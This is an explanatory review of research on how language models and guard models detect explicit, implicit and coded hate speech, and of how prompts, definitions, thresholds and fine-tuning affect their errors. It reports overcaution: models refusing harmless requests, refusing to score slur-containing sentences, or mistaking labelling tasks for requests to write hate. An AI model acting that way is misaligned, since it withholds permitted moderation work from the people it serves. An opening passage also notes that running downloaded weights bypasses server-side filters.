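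*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) illustrates this with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that avoids some political topics. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers monitor prompts and replies, and interrupt or overwrite the sensitive ones. Running the downloaded weights avoids those filters, but the model keeps the reluctance it learned in training. Other developers have reduced that reluctance by further training or by editing parameters, with little loss of ability elsewhere. Censored and uncensored models may therefore differ in pretraining, later training or filters, and a five-point gap between two groups of models does not show which of these mattered.

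### Over-flagging in 2024 and since

An older study, *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), found a problem that better accuracy can hide. It tested the chat models LLaMA-2-7b (Meta), Mixtral-8x7b (Mistral) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (OpenAI) on the *Latent Hatred*, SBIC and ToxiGen datasets, asking the question in five ways.

LLaMA-2 and Mixtral flagged too many harmless texts as hateful. On *Latent Hatred*, Mixtral's detection rate was 20 to 50 points higher than its precision, depending on the form of the question, which means its false alarms outnumbered its misses. The models usually made this mistake when a harmless text mentioned a group alongside an unpleasant subject, such as a news headline about vandals targeting the home of Black women. The harmless sentences in ToxiGen lack this combination, and the models over-flagged them much less. On *Latent Hatred*, Mixtral's stated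 confidence was also no better than chance at separating right labels from wrong ones.

GPT-3.5 was fairly balanced, and if anything missed slightly more than it falsely flagged. But the comparison that Kath and colleagues cite found that GPT-3.5 labelled too much as abusive. The same model can evidently look too strict or too lenient depending on the posts and the question.

Zhang and colleagues were looking for exaggerated safety behaviour, such as a chatbot refusing a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer program. Their results show that aligned models can over-flag, but not that alignment was the cause, because they did not test unaligned versions of the three models.

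Later research has not found a consistent direction of error. *Two Wrongs, No Right* reports on three open-weight models. Zephyr classified 72.9% of offensive texts as benign and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. Mistral wrongly flagged 60.4% of the texts that were not hate speech, and Qwen also flagged too many. The best-known version of Zephyr is a retrained Mistral model. If the researchers used that version, two models with similar pretraining erred in opposite directions, which would suggest that later training caused the difference.

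Newer proprietary models both miss hate speech and flag text that isn't hateful. GPT-5-mini misses half of SoftHateBench's insinuations but flags a fair amount of text that is merely rude. GPT-5 classified neutral metaphors in *ParsHate*'s Persian tweets as hate.

Safety training does not guarantee a good detector, even in guard models, which developers train specifically to label text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested three guard models on implicit hate and on harmless contrast cases in several languages. One of them, PolyGuard, missed only 0.7% to 5.7% of the implicit hate in most languages, but it also flagged 57% to 69% of the harmless cases.

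In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless cases and still missed 15.9% of the implicit hate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of text, was about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.86 for native speakers. In Hindi written in Latin letters, the three guard models missed between 40.0% and 77.1% of the implicit hate. The exact rates are uncertain because the test has only about 20 templates for implicit hate in each language.

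### Proprietary and open-weight models

Su and colleagues give separate averages for proprietary and open-source models, and they count DeepSeek-V3.1 as proprietary. But DeepSeek offers the model's weights for download, and NVIDIA (2025) dates their release on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to 20 August 2025. So only one of the two models in the proprietary average, GPT-5-mini, is actually proprietary. The table shows the average detection rates before and after moving DeepSeek-V3.1 to the open-source group.

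| Group | Hard | Argument | Coded name | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary, as published (2 models) | 87.3% | 53.1% | 33.9% | 37.2% |
| Open, as published (4 models) | 91.1% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| Proprietary, corrected (GPT-5-mini only) | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Open, corrected (5 models) | 89.5% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 26.1% |

In the published averages, the open models lead by about 12 points on arguments and 11 on coded names. After the correction, which moves one model from the proprietary group to the open group, GPT-5-mini leads by about 11 points on arguments and 10 on coded names. Because moving one model reverses the result, the comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of openness. The corrected comparison also includes only one proprietary model and five open ones, three of which have only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

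Size does not explain the ranking either. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, though it uses only 37 billion at a time, and it caught about half as many of the arguments as Gemma3-4B did. Gemma3-4B leaned toward the "offensive" label in the persona study, which suggests that its high detection rates come partly from a general tendency to flag texts. When Su and colleagues added harmless texts, GPT-5-mini was clearly more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS. This is good evidence that GPT-5-mini is the best detector of the three, but GPT-OSS also comes from OpenAI, so the difference could be due to size or training as easily as to whether the weights are public.

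*ParsHate* compares GPT-5 with open-weight models fine-tuned on Persian tweets. The fine-tuned LLaMA-3 and Gemma-3 both had an F1 of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate, but only 3 and 6 on implicit hate. Implicit tweets are 7% of the hateful tweets in the dataset, but they made up 31% of LLaMA-3's misses and 22% of GPT-5's. If the test tweets have the same mix as the whole dataset, LLaMA-3 was about six times as likely to miss an implicit tweet as an explicit one, and GPT-5 was nearly four times as likely.

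GPT-5's misses were less concentrated on implicit hate than LLaMA-3's, but the two models also learned the task differently. LLaMA-3 was fine-tuned on examples in which 93% of the hate was explicit, which may have trained it to detect mainly explicit hate. Fine-tuning can also give the open model an advantage, as it did for RoBERTa on *Latent Hatred*.

Whether a model is open or proprietary seems to matter more for refusing to write hate than for detecting it, though there are exceptions even in refusal. In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models and two proprietary ones with requests for antisemitic or dangerous content. It scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it refused and avoided harmful output.

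GPT-4o scored 94, ahead of nearly all the open-weight models. The newer GPT-5 scored 75, below Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4, which scored 84. ADL suggests GPT-5 may have scored lower than GPT-4o because OpenAI designed it to give partial, safe answers where GPT-4o would have refused. GPT-OSS-20B scored 99, largely because it refused almost everything, and Gemma-3 came last with 57.

SoftHateBench ranks Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS-20B in the opposite order from ADL's study. Gemma3-4B had the highest detection rates of the five open-weight models in every tier, while GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest on insinuations. The two studies may have used different sizes of Gemma-3, and ADL searched replies for keywords, which can misclassify them. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that models that refuse more also detect more.

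### Disagreement among commercial systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, found that proprietary systems often disagree with one another, whereas they would mostly agree if being proprietary made a system an accurate detector. The study ran 1.3 million sentences through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

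Fasching and Lelkes built the hostile sentences from interchangeable parts. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, sometimes followed by a call to act against the group. The set of sentences was therefore the same for every group except for the group's name.

The average score for these sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, fell between the two. Scores differed even among OpenAI's own systems. For sentences about Christians, its moderation service averaged 0.814 and GPT-4o averaged 0.588.

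The systems disagree partly because they score on different scales. A moderation service reports its confidence that a text breaks a rule, whereas a general model rates the text according to its prompt. A score of 0.6 from one system may therefore lead to the same decision as 0.9 from another. Mistral's moderation service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. The threshold at which the general models called a sentence hate speech depended on the group.

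Other differences are too large for the scales to explain. Mistral's service scored friendly sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's service scored them at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes also tested sentences that praised a group while using a slur for it. When the slur was for Black people, Claude scored the sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. All these systems could presumably detect that the sentences were worded as praise. They seem to differ in whether they treat a sentence as hateful because it contains a slur or mentions a hateful group, regardless of the rest of its wording.

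Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs in them, which Fasching and Lelkes take as a sign of built-in safeguards. In this case, safety training probably did make the model less useful as a detector, but by making it refuse, not by making it fail to recognise the hostility.

The study offers little evidence about coded hate speech because its hostile sentences are openly hostile. It also measures how much the models disagree, not how accurate they are. The Annenberg School for Communication, where the study originated, says a comparison with human judgments is still in progress. The four general models date from 2024, so their successors may agree more closely.

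### Does size alone help?

Boudraa and colleagues tested how well models of about a billion parameters or fewer find the words in a post that carry its implied hostility. Size made no consistent difference. In one comparison on *Latent Hatred*, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 scored about two F1 points higher than the 135-million-parameter version. In another, the smaller version scored one point higher. A one-billion-parameter Llama model scored about the same as the larger SmolLM2 in the first comparison and 3.5 points higher in the second.

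In the same study, the instruction-tuned versions of four models scored 1.3 to 1.7 F1 points higher than the untuned versions on *Latent Hatred* and 1.7 to 2.3 points higher on SBIC. Both versions of each model are the same size and presumably had the same pretraining, so the tuning probably caused the gain. However, the reference answers came from an OpenAI model, so the tuned versions may have scored better partly because their answers are more like those of another tuned model. Safety alignment may also be only a small part of instruction tuning.

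These models are too small to show what happens at the scale of a modern chat model, and results for larger models do not settle the question. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* found that larger models gave more ideologically consistent labels when they adopted personas, which could just as easily make them more partisan moderators as better ones. Ibrahim and Zaki's test cannot separate the effects of size and training, because the sizes of the leading proprietary models are not public.

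### Which comparisons can show a cause

To show that safety alignment improves detection, researchers would need two versions of one model that differ only in their safety training. Both would need the same instructions and the same hateful and harmless posts, and both would have to run without external filters. Selvaganapathy and Nasim do not claim to have isolated alignment in this way. Their result can help someone choose between deployed systems, but it does not show that adding safety training to a given model would improve its labels. Researchers could test that with an openly documented model such as Olmo 3 by repeating its later training without the safety examples.

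Boudraa and colleagues' pairs support a causal reading, but only for instruction tuning in very small models. The persona experiments also support one, because researchers can change the persona without changing the rest of the prompt. These experiments show that a persona can change a model's labels, but they don't show which labels are right.

Fasching and Lelkes change only the group named in a sentence, so they can show that the name affects a given system's score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, cautions that causal claims about harm to groups require tests with matched targets, and this design partly meets that requirement. The design cannot explain why two companies' systems score differently, because the systems differ in nearly everything.

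Comparing proprietary and open-weight models does not show that being proprietary improves detection. Publishing a model's weights does not change how it labels a post, as long as the same weights run with the same instructions and filters. If proprietary models do detect coded hate better, the reason must be another difference, such as their training, their size or the systems around them.

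## How much of the failure comes from the zero-shot system prompt?

Su and colleagues gave all six general models in SoftHateBench the same short instructions and report no test of other wording, so their results can't show how many misses the wording caused. On other datasets, researchers found that varying the prompt changed yes-or-no labelling scores by between almost nothing and about 19 points. The general models' average detection rate fell by almost 60 points between the hard posts and the insinuations, so a better prompt would probably close only part of that gap. This is a rough guess, because none of the other datasets consists of soft hate speech.

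### The instructions in SoftHateBench

Su and colleagues told each model that it was a content-moderation system and should check the input for hate speech "or other harmful content". They listed three kinds of content to look for:

- hateful or discriminatory content aimed at protected or identifiable groups
- threats, incitement, and dehumanising or derogatory slurs
- advocacy of exclusion, harm or the removal of rights

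The model had to answer "hateful" if any such content was present and "safe" otherwise. It had to return a single label in JSON, without any explanation.

Most of this wording encourages flagging. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, and one match is enough. "Identifiable" groups would also include men and the rich, so a model that exempted attacks on them was applying a narrower rule than the prompt's. Over-applying these instructions would have produced false alarms, but on SoftHateBench the models mostly produced misses.

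The instructions do not mention implied meaning, however. In the argument version of the headscarf post, a literal reader would find no threat or slur. They would also find no open advocacy of exclusion, since the writer reports bans on religious clothing but doesn't call for one. That leaves "discriminatory content", and the reader could reasonably decide that a report of a ban is not discriminatory in itself and answer "safe". A reader who draws the intended conclusion, that Muslim women should not wear headscarves in public institutions, could answer "hateful" under the same instructions, because that conclusion advocates exclusion.

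The human annotators judged whether a reader could infer a hostile opinion from the text, whereas the models had to decide whether hateful content was present. A model could interpret a text as the annotators did and still answer "safe", which SoftHateBench would count as a miss.

Su and colleagues gave the guard models the texts without these instructions, which partly tests whether the prompt causes the failure. The guard models' average detection rate still fell from 70.4% on hard posts to 17.8% on insinuations, a drop nearly as large as that of the general models. A large drop can therefore occur without this particular prompt. Prompts in general could still contribute, because guard models have their own safety policies, which may be just as literal.

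The prompt's effect would be simple to test directly because the dataset is public. Researchers could rerun the evaluation with one added sentence telling the model to treat a text as hate speech if it implies a hostile conclusion without stating it. They would also need to include harmless political arguments to see how many the new sentence causes the model to flag.

### Five prompts for the same posts

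The most detailed study of prompt wording, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025), tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models labelled 11,315 Twitter posts about Jews, Israel and antisemitism, 1,953 of which human annotators had judged antisemitic.

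The annotators had used the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), which many governments have adopted. Critics object that some of its examples about Israel threaten free speech. Patel and colleagues built their five prompts around the same definition:

| Prompt | What the model received |
|---|---|
| No definition | The post and a request to classify it |
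| Short definition | The same, with the core IHRA definition |
| Full policy | The definition with its explanatory text and examples, 767 tokens (word fragments) in all |
| Step by step | The full policy and the phrase "Let's think step by step" |
| Guided steps | The policy and five specific steps to work through |

Patel and colleagues call the last prompt Guided-CoT, after "chain of thought". They modelled its steps on the way human annotators work:

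1. Break the post into parts.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, ambiguous phrasing, quotation or news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and its examples.
5. Judge whether the author's stance toward Jews is favourable.

The short definition made little difference. Most models' F1 stayed the same or fell slightly, and only QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason, gained noticeably, by 0.03. The full policy helped most models but made Llama 8B and Mistral 24B worse. Neither of these two mentioned the IHRA definition when asked to define antisemitism, so Patel and colleagues suggest that they had seen less of it in training. But the DeepSeek model did not mention it either, and the full policy did not make that model worse.

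Adding "Let's think step by step" also had mixed effects, lowering Llama 70B's F1 by 0.02. The phrase barely tested reasoning in Mistral 8B, whose replies averaged 65 tokens with it and 64 without it. Mistral 8B began to reason only when the phrase was separated from all other text.

Guided steps worked better than the plain step-by-step prompt. To reduce the influence of chance, Patel and colleagues had six of the models label every post 30 times and took the majority verdict. They left out the two Gemma models, which had flagged far too many harmless posts. With guided steps, F1 was higher for all six models, by between 0.03 and 0.13, and Llama 8B gained the most. Llama 70B had the best score, 0.66, which was 0.09 higher than with the full policy alone. A filter that flagged every post would score 0.29 on this dataset.

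Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. For every model, the three steps that mattered most were checking for hidden tones such as sarcasm and criticism, asking about the author's purpose, and making the final judgment of stance. Breaking the post into parts helped only Mistral 8B, whose F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.44 without that step. Most models may have done slightly better without the step that told them to compare the post with the definition.

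The guided prompt also produced more usable answers. Llama 8B sometimes refused to label a post because it wrongly treated the task as a request to write antisemitic content. The guided prompt reduced its refusal rate to 0.07%. The Gemma models often answered "ambiguous" or "potentially" instead of yes or no, but did so less often with the guided prompt.

These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Patel and colleagues designed and tested the guided prompt on the same dataset. They also did not separate coded antisemitism from explicit antisemitism. The step that mentions coded language also covers criticism, quotation and news, so its benefit may have little to do with coded language.

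### More detection or fewer false alarms?

A rise in F1 can come from catching more hateful posts or from flagging fewer harmless ones. Llama 70B's rise from 0.57 to 0.66 could have happened in either of these ways:

- If the model caught 78% of the antisemitic posts with both prompts, its false-positive rate fell from about 20% to 12%.
- If its false-positive rate was 12% with both prompts, its detection rate rose from about 63% to 78%.

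A prompt that worked by reducing false alarms would not help a model catch the insinuations it misses. Fewer false alarms seem to account for at least part of the gain, because the most useful guided steps concern sarcasm, criticism, reporting and awareness-raising, which are all reasons not to flag a post that contains hostile words.

A comparison with a fine-tuned model shows the same pattern more clearly. Other researchers had trained GPT-3.5 on about 22,000 labelled samples and tested it on 6,941 posts from an earlier version of the dataset. On the same posts, Llama 70B with guided steps reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for GPT-3.5. Llama's higher score came entirely from fewer false alarms. It flagged 8% of the posts that weren't antisemitic, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5, but caught slightly fewer of the antisemitic ones, 78% compared with 80%.

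The models still made some errors with the guided prompt. Patel and colleagues examined 260 posts that all eight models got wrong and found that most were quotations or news reports. The models also flagged a post about a baseball player whose nickname resembles a slur. Some errors could not have been fixed by any prompt, because the annotators could look at images, links and replies that the models never received.

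### Competing definitions of hate speech

Patel and colleagues varied how much of one definition the models saw. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) compared seven definitions while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Dragomir tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small and by now rather old, on an extended version of HateCheck with 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless sentences.

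| Definition in the prompt | Llama: detection rate | Llama: false-positive rate | Qwen: detection rate | Qwen: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: explicit abuse of a protected group | 97% | 43% | 95% | 31% |
| Intent: hostility judged by overall meaning | 96% | 41% | 96% | 32% |
| Restrictive: open endorsement of harm or exclusion | 93% | 36% | 93% | 23% |
| Based on Meta's policy | 97% | 39% | 96% | 29% |
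| Based on Reddit's policy | 94% | 32% | 97% | 28% |
| Based on Croatian criminal law | 98% | 47% | 82% | 21% |
| Theoretical list of inclusions and exclusions | 96% | 42% | 91% | 27% |

Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% throughout, even though its mix of errors changed. The restrictive definition reduced false positives in both models, but both also missed more hate. The Croatian definition gave Llama its highest detection and false-positive rates and Qwen its lowest, so testing that definition on one model would not have predicted its effect on the other.

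The Reddit-based definition reduced both missed hate speech and false positives in two comparisons. It slightly raised Qwen's detection rate and lowered its false-positive rate compared with the basic definition, and it improved both rates for Llama compared with the restrictive definition. Dragomir attributes this to the definition's practical moderation language. That seems plausible, but the definitions also differ in length, scope and tone.

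Dragomir used the same correct answers for all seven definitions, so some apparent misses may be cases where the model followed its instructions. The theoretical definition excludes attacks based on gender, but HateCheck contains many hateful sentences about women. The Croatian law concerns public incitement to violence or hatred, and many insults would not qualify. Qwen's 82% detection rate under that definition may partly reflect a careful reading of the law.

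Llama misclassified 355 sentences under all seven definitions, and Qwen misclassified 228. At least 316 of Llama's 355 were harmless sentences, mostly ones that quoted or criticised hate, such as "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." At least 135 of Qwen's 228 were of the same kind. Dragomir concludes that the models have trouble working out how a speaker is using hostile language, and that changing the definition would not fix this. However, all seven prompts shared a template without examples or reasoning, so a different kind of prompt might still help.

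These persistent errors are mostly the reverse of those in SoftHateBench, where the models missed hostile text that contained no hostile words. HateCheck includes some implicit hate, and Llama caught between 81% and 89% of it depending on the definition, with the lowest rate under the restrictive one. But these implicit sentences are fairly blunt, such as the claim that putting an immigrant in charge is "the biggest mistake anyone can make". None of the seven definitions includes an instruction to count conclusions that the text leaves unstated, and adding one is the change most likely to matter for soft hate speech.

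*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) also found that definitions have unpredictable effects. The study asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-3B whether short reports described antisemitic incidents. The reports of real incidents came from ADL and from AMCHA, a group that monitors American campuses. GPT-4o wrote the harmless reports, about events such as a Passover meal or a Jewish folk dance class.

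Adding definitions reduced GPT-4o's detection rate on the ADL incidents from 97.6% to 90.8% but hardly changed its rate on the AMCHA incidents. GPT-4o raised no false alarms with or without the definitions. Llama detected over 98% of the incidents either way, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 13.4% with definitions. Incident reports are easier to judge than coded posts because they usually state what happened.

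Paschalides and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in "decision models", which take written criteria and choose among fixed answers. Giving the models a dataset's own definition changed up to 28% of their labels but did not consistently make them more accurate. Splitting the definition into several questions significantly improved results in only 20% of comparisons. The guided steps that helped with antisemitism may therefore have worked more because of the choice of questions than because of the splitting itself.

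### Labelled examples

A few labelled examples can show a model how a dataset's labels separate hate speech from other posts, which is hard to put into a definition. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that adding a few such examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's F1 on Urdu posts written in Latin letters from 0.67 to 0.86, its precision from 0.68 to 0.83 and its recall from 0.81 to 0.90.

Precision and recall both rose, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more or fewer posts. The zero-shot F1 is lower than both the precision and the recall, which is impossible for a single class in a single test, so these figures must be averages over classes or runs. The recall figure may therefore not be the share of hateful posts the model detected. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and examples in Roman Urdu probably helped it more than examples in English would help a current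 model.

Working in English, however, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026, *From Specialization to Generalization*) could not find a few-shot prompt that matched their zero-shot prompt for Qwen3-4B. They cite earlier studies in which examples made hate speech detection worse or helped only in some languages.

Whether examples or definitions work better may depend on what a model has to recognise. Halevy and colleagues also had GPT-4o name the type of antisemitism in each AMCHA report. For historical tropes, the category closest to coded hate speech, its F1 was 53 out of 100 with neither, 65 with examples and 73 with definitions. For damage to property, examples raised F1 from 67 to 74, while definitions slightly lowered it. Definitions may have helped more with tropes because a definition can cover more of them than a single example. But the prompt told GPT-4o to assume that every incident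 was antisemitic, so these results don't show that definitions would help it detect a trope in an ordinary post.

### Output format and decision threshold

Su and colleagues' ban on explanations may have caused models to miss some hate speech, because a model that has to give its label immediately cannot first write out the implied conclusion. Patel and colleagues let their models write freely before giving a label, citing earlier evidence that strict formats reduce performance. But they did not test a label-only format for comparison, so their results do not show how much it reduces performance. The ban had less effect on GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it produces the JSON.

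The required answer format can also affect a model's score without affecting its judgment. Edman and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters often failed to answer "yes" or "no" when told to, which helped push some of its scores below chance. When their models had to choose among several categories, training them to answer with a letter worked much better than training them to answer with the category's full name. Su and colleagues' general models only had to choose between two words, so the format probably affected their scores less.

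The decision threshold is the point at which a model's suspicion becomes a flag. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" gives each word a score and normally picks the higher one:

flag the post if score("yes") − score("no") > t, where t is normally 0

An operator with access to the scores can choose another value of t. A lower value catches more hateful posts but also flags more harmless ones. No value of t can separate a hateful post from a harmless one with the same score difference.

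A prompt can have much the same effect by changing the scores. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) told Qwen2.5-7B to take on various personality types. The model favoured "yes" for every post in a dataset of about 20,600 with one type, but leaned slightly toward "no" with another.

Ordinary instructions can also change how readily a model labels text as hateful. *ELPO* (2025) describes a method that automatically rewrites prompts to improve their results. For one hate speech dataset, the method turned a plain question into instructions that require "clear, convincing" evidence of harmful intent and allow a "yes" only if the text is unequivocally hateful. Many insinuations would go unflagged under this rule because their writers usually deny any ill will. A prompt that suits a dataset of open abuse could therefore work poorly on soft hate speech.

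The threshold for flagging a text probably accounts for some of the misses in SoftHateBench, because the three models it also tested on harmless texts rarely flagged those texts. How many more insinuations a lower threshold would catch depends on whether the missed ones score higher than the harmless texts. The one-word verdicts don't include these scores, but researchers could measure them directly in the open-weight models.

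### Zero-shot prompting and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model the boundary that a prompt has to describe. Edman and colleagues combined 36 English datasets, with about 650,000 examples, and trained Qwen3-4B on them. They tested three versions of the model on the same questions: one with no extra training, one trained on all the datasets except the one being tested, and one trained on all the datasets. The table gives macro-F1 for the five tasks where the model only has to decide whether a post belongs to a hateful or offensive class, and the average over all 17 tasks.

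| Task | Zero-shot | Trained on the other datasets | Trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 (misogyny) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| EDOS (sexism) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| HASOC19 (hateful or offensive posts) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| HatEval19 (hate against women or immigrants) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| OffensEval20 (offensive posts) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
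| Mean of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

Full training raised the average score by about 20 points across all 17 tasks, but by only 11 across the five yes-or-no tasks. Many of the other tasks require a model to use a dataset's own categories, which are hard to guess without training. Even on the yes-or-no tasks, nearly half the gain appeared only when the model had trained on the dataset being tested. Some of that gain probably comes from learning how that dataset's annotators label posts, which would help little on another platform.

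Training did not always help. On HatEval19, the fully trained model scored slightly lower than the untrained one, and GPT-5-mini, with only a prompt, scored higher than both, at 66.8. These scores also do not show whether training mainly improved detection or reduced false alarms.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of fine-tuning over a good prompt. Edman and colleagues asked a simple question without a definition, and acknowledge that they did not optimise it. Llama 70B narrowly beat the fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which shows that a carefully designed prompt can sometimes match fine-tuning.

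Fine-tuning may also fail to improve detection of coded hate speech. Edman and colleagues trained on posts from *Latent Hatred* but did not test on them, and none of their 17 tasks measures implicit hate separately. The LLaMA-3 model fine-tuned on *ParsHate*'s mostly explicit examples did well on explicit hate but scored close to zero on implicit hate.

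## Do the models lack knowledge of the codes, or fail to draw the inference?

Models miss coded hate speech for at least two reasons. Sometimes they do not know that an expression is a code, and sometimes they understand every word but do not infer the hostile conclusion. Large models know many established codes but do worse with recent and rare ones. It is less clear how often inference is the problem, because the main experiment on it gave the models a hint that could itself be openly hostile.

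A Gab post promoting a petition against "dual citizens" serving in government is an example of the knowledge problem. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre et al., 2024) explains that the phrase alludes to a claim that all American Jews are also citizens of Israel, and to an old suspicion about their loyalty. Nothing in the post reveals this, so a model with no prior knowledge of the code cannot infer its meaning, though a one-line glossary entry would supply it.

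SoftHateBench's argument that a certain group increases crime in the writer's town is an example of the inference problem. A model can understand every claim in it and still miss the implied conclusion that the group should go. To catch this, the model would need instructions or training to work out what the writer wants readers to conclude.

### Dog whistle tests from 2024

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested four models, now several generations old, on 100 sentences. Fifty contained a dog whistle, 25 used a similar term innocently and 25 contained no such term. The models had to decide whether a dog whistle was present, identify it and define it. The table shows the accuracy of the two best models and of crowd workers.

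| | Is one present? | Which expression is it? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 66.8% | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 85.0% | 59.8% | 54.6% |
| Gemini, zero-shot | 81.0% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 86.6% | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| Gemini, few-shot | 86.7% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

The models often found a sentence suspicious without knowing the code in it, and sometimes picked out a different expression that was provocative but not coded. A yes-or-no score therefore overstates what they knew. They still knew more than the crowd workers, even though the crowd workers could choose their answers from a list of seven options.

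Kruk and colleagues then told the models what a term meant as a dog whistle and asked which of about ten sentences used it that way. When they kept only the answers that stayed the same over repeated runs, 96.2% of the uses that GPT-4 identified as coded were coded, but this filter also made it miss more coded uses.

They used the same method to collect 16,550 coded uses from Reddit and the US Congress. In a manual check of 400, 85.3% were correct, or 89.4% counting hidden meanings that were not in the glossary. Most of the remaining errors involved speakers who referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. In one, a member of Congress warned of Muslims' fears that the campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. To classify such cases correctly, a model has to work out the speaker's attitude as well as know the code.

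Sasse and colleagues set the harder task of discovering dog whistles that nobody had pointed out. Each system received about a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and had to find the rest. Earlier methods, which mostly look for words used in similar ways, generally scored below 5 out of 100 on a version of F1 weighted toward precision. A new system built around language models scored 23 on Reddit posts that all contained a dog whistle, but below 6 on Gab and below 5 on Twitter.

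On Twitter, the small model Llama 3.1 8B found 60% of the dog whistles, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions were correct. The true share of correct suggestions may be somewhat higher, because a real dog whistle missing from the glossary would have counted as an error.

### Coded terms in newer tests

*Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on posts from extremist platforms that contained semi-coded terms. Most of these terms are "Muslim" or "Islam" with an insulting syllable added. GPT-4 scored each post for hatred toward Muslims from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.88.

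Mustafa and colleagues conclude that advanced models understand the terms, but the test was fairly easy. The insult is partly visible in the spelling, and the prompt named Muslims as the possible target. The study also compared the average score with the midpoint of the scale rather than with scores for harmless posts, so a model that gave a high score to anything about Muslims would have passed.

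"Mohammedan", an old-fashioned word for Muslim, is a better test because it contains no visible insult. GPT-4 gave a score of 0.9 to a post predicting that France would fall to "mohammedan wretches", but only 0.1 to a remark that someone's "Mohammedan friends" would give them a quick boost. Its explanation of the second score included that the term was outdated and that some people might find it disrespectful. GPT-4 had learned the connotation but did not infer hostility from it, and many readers would agree with that judgment.

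GPT-4 was less reliable at naming the theme of a post, even though the prompt described all the posts as Islamophobic. Its F1 score ranged from 0.53 for hostility toward Muslim immigrants to 0.88 for attacks on the Prophet Muhammad, which often contain the same few telltale words.

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied the slang of Incels, a misogynistic forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. The best of seven open-weight models, Llama-3.3 70B, reached an F1 of 80.0 out of 100 at recognising Incels slang and 64.4 at recognising Stormfront's. The Incels terms may have been easier because 570 of the 1,401 contain one of seven common word parts, such as "maxx" or "cel". When Llama-3.3 had to define Incels terms without any context, only 44.7% of its definitions were correct. In one post, it took "ER" to mean extreme emotional distress or rage, when the letters are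 the initials of a mass murderer.

Coded language is also a problem outside hate speech. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected Chinese-language reviews from Google Maps in which customers hid complaints, often by using words that sound like other words. In Chinese, "newspaper eat" sounds like "not tasty" when said quickly. All the models tested received a definition and examples of coded language. Even with this help, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, detected coded reviews with an F1 of 0.78, followed by Gemini-2.5-Flash at 0.77 and GPT-5-mini at 0.74. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.56 and 0.46.

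### Why new codes outrun the training data

Codes that people coin after a developer stops collecting training data are missing from the model's built-in knowledge, and those coined shortly before may appear in the data only a few times. Sasse and colleagues found that their best systems usually returned older, well-known dog whistles and had more trouble with newer ones such as "jogger", which became a racial code after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery in 2020. Even the results on older terms may be too favourable, because the models could have seen the published glossary during training.

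Developers also usually remove toxic text from pretraining data. De Kock and colleagues suggest that this could limit how well a model understands extremist language, since it removes many of the posts in which people use the codes. They did not compare models trained with and without such text, so the size of this effect is unknown.

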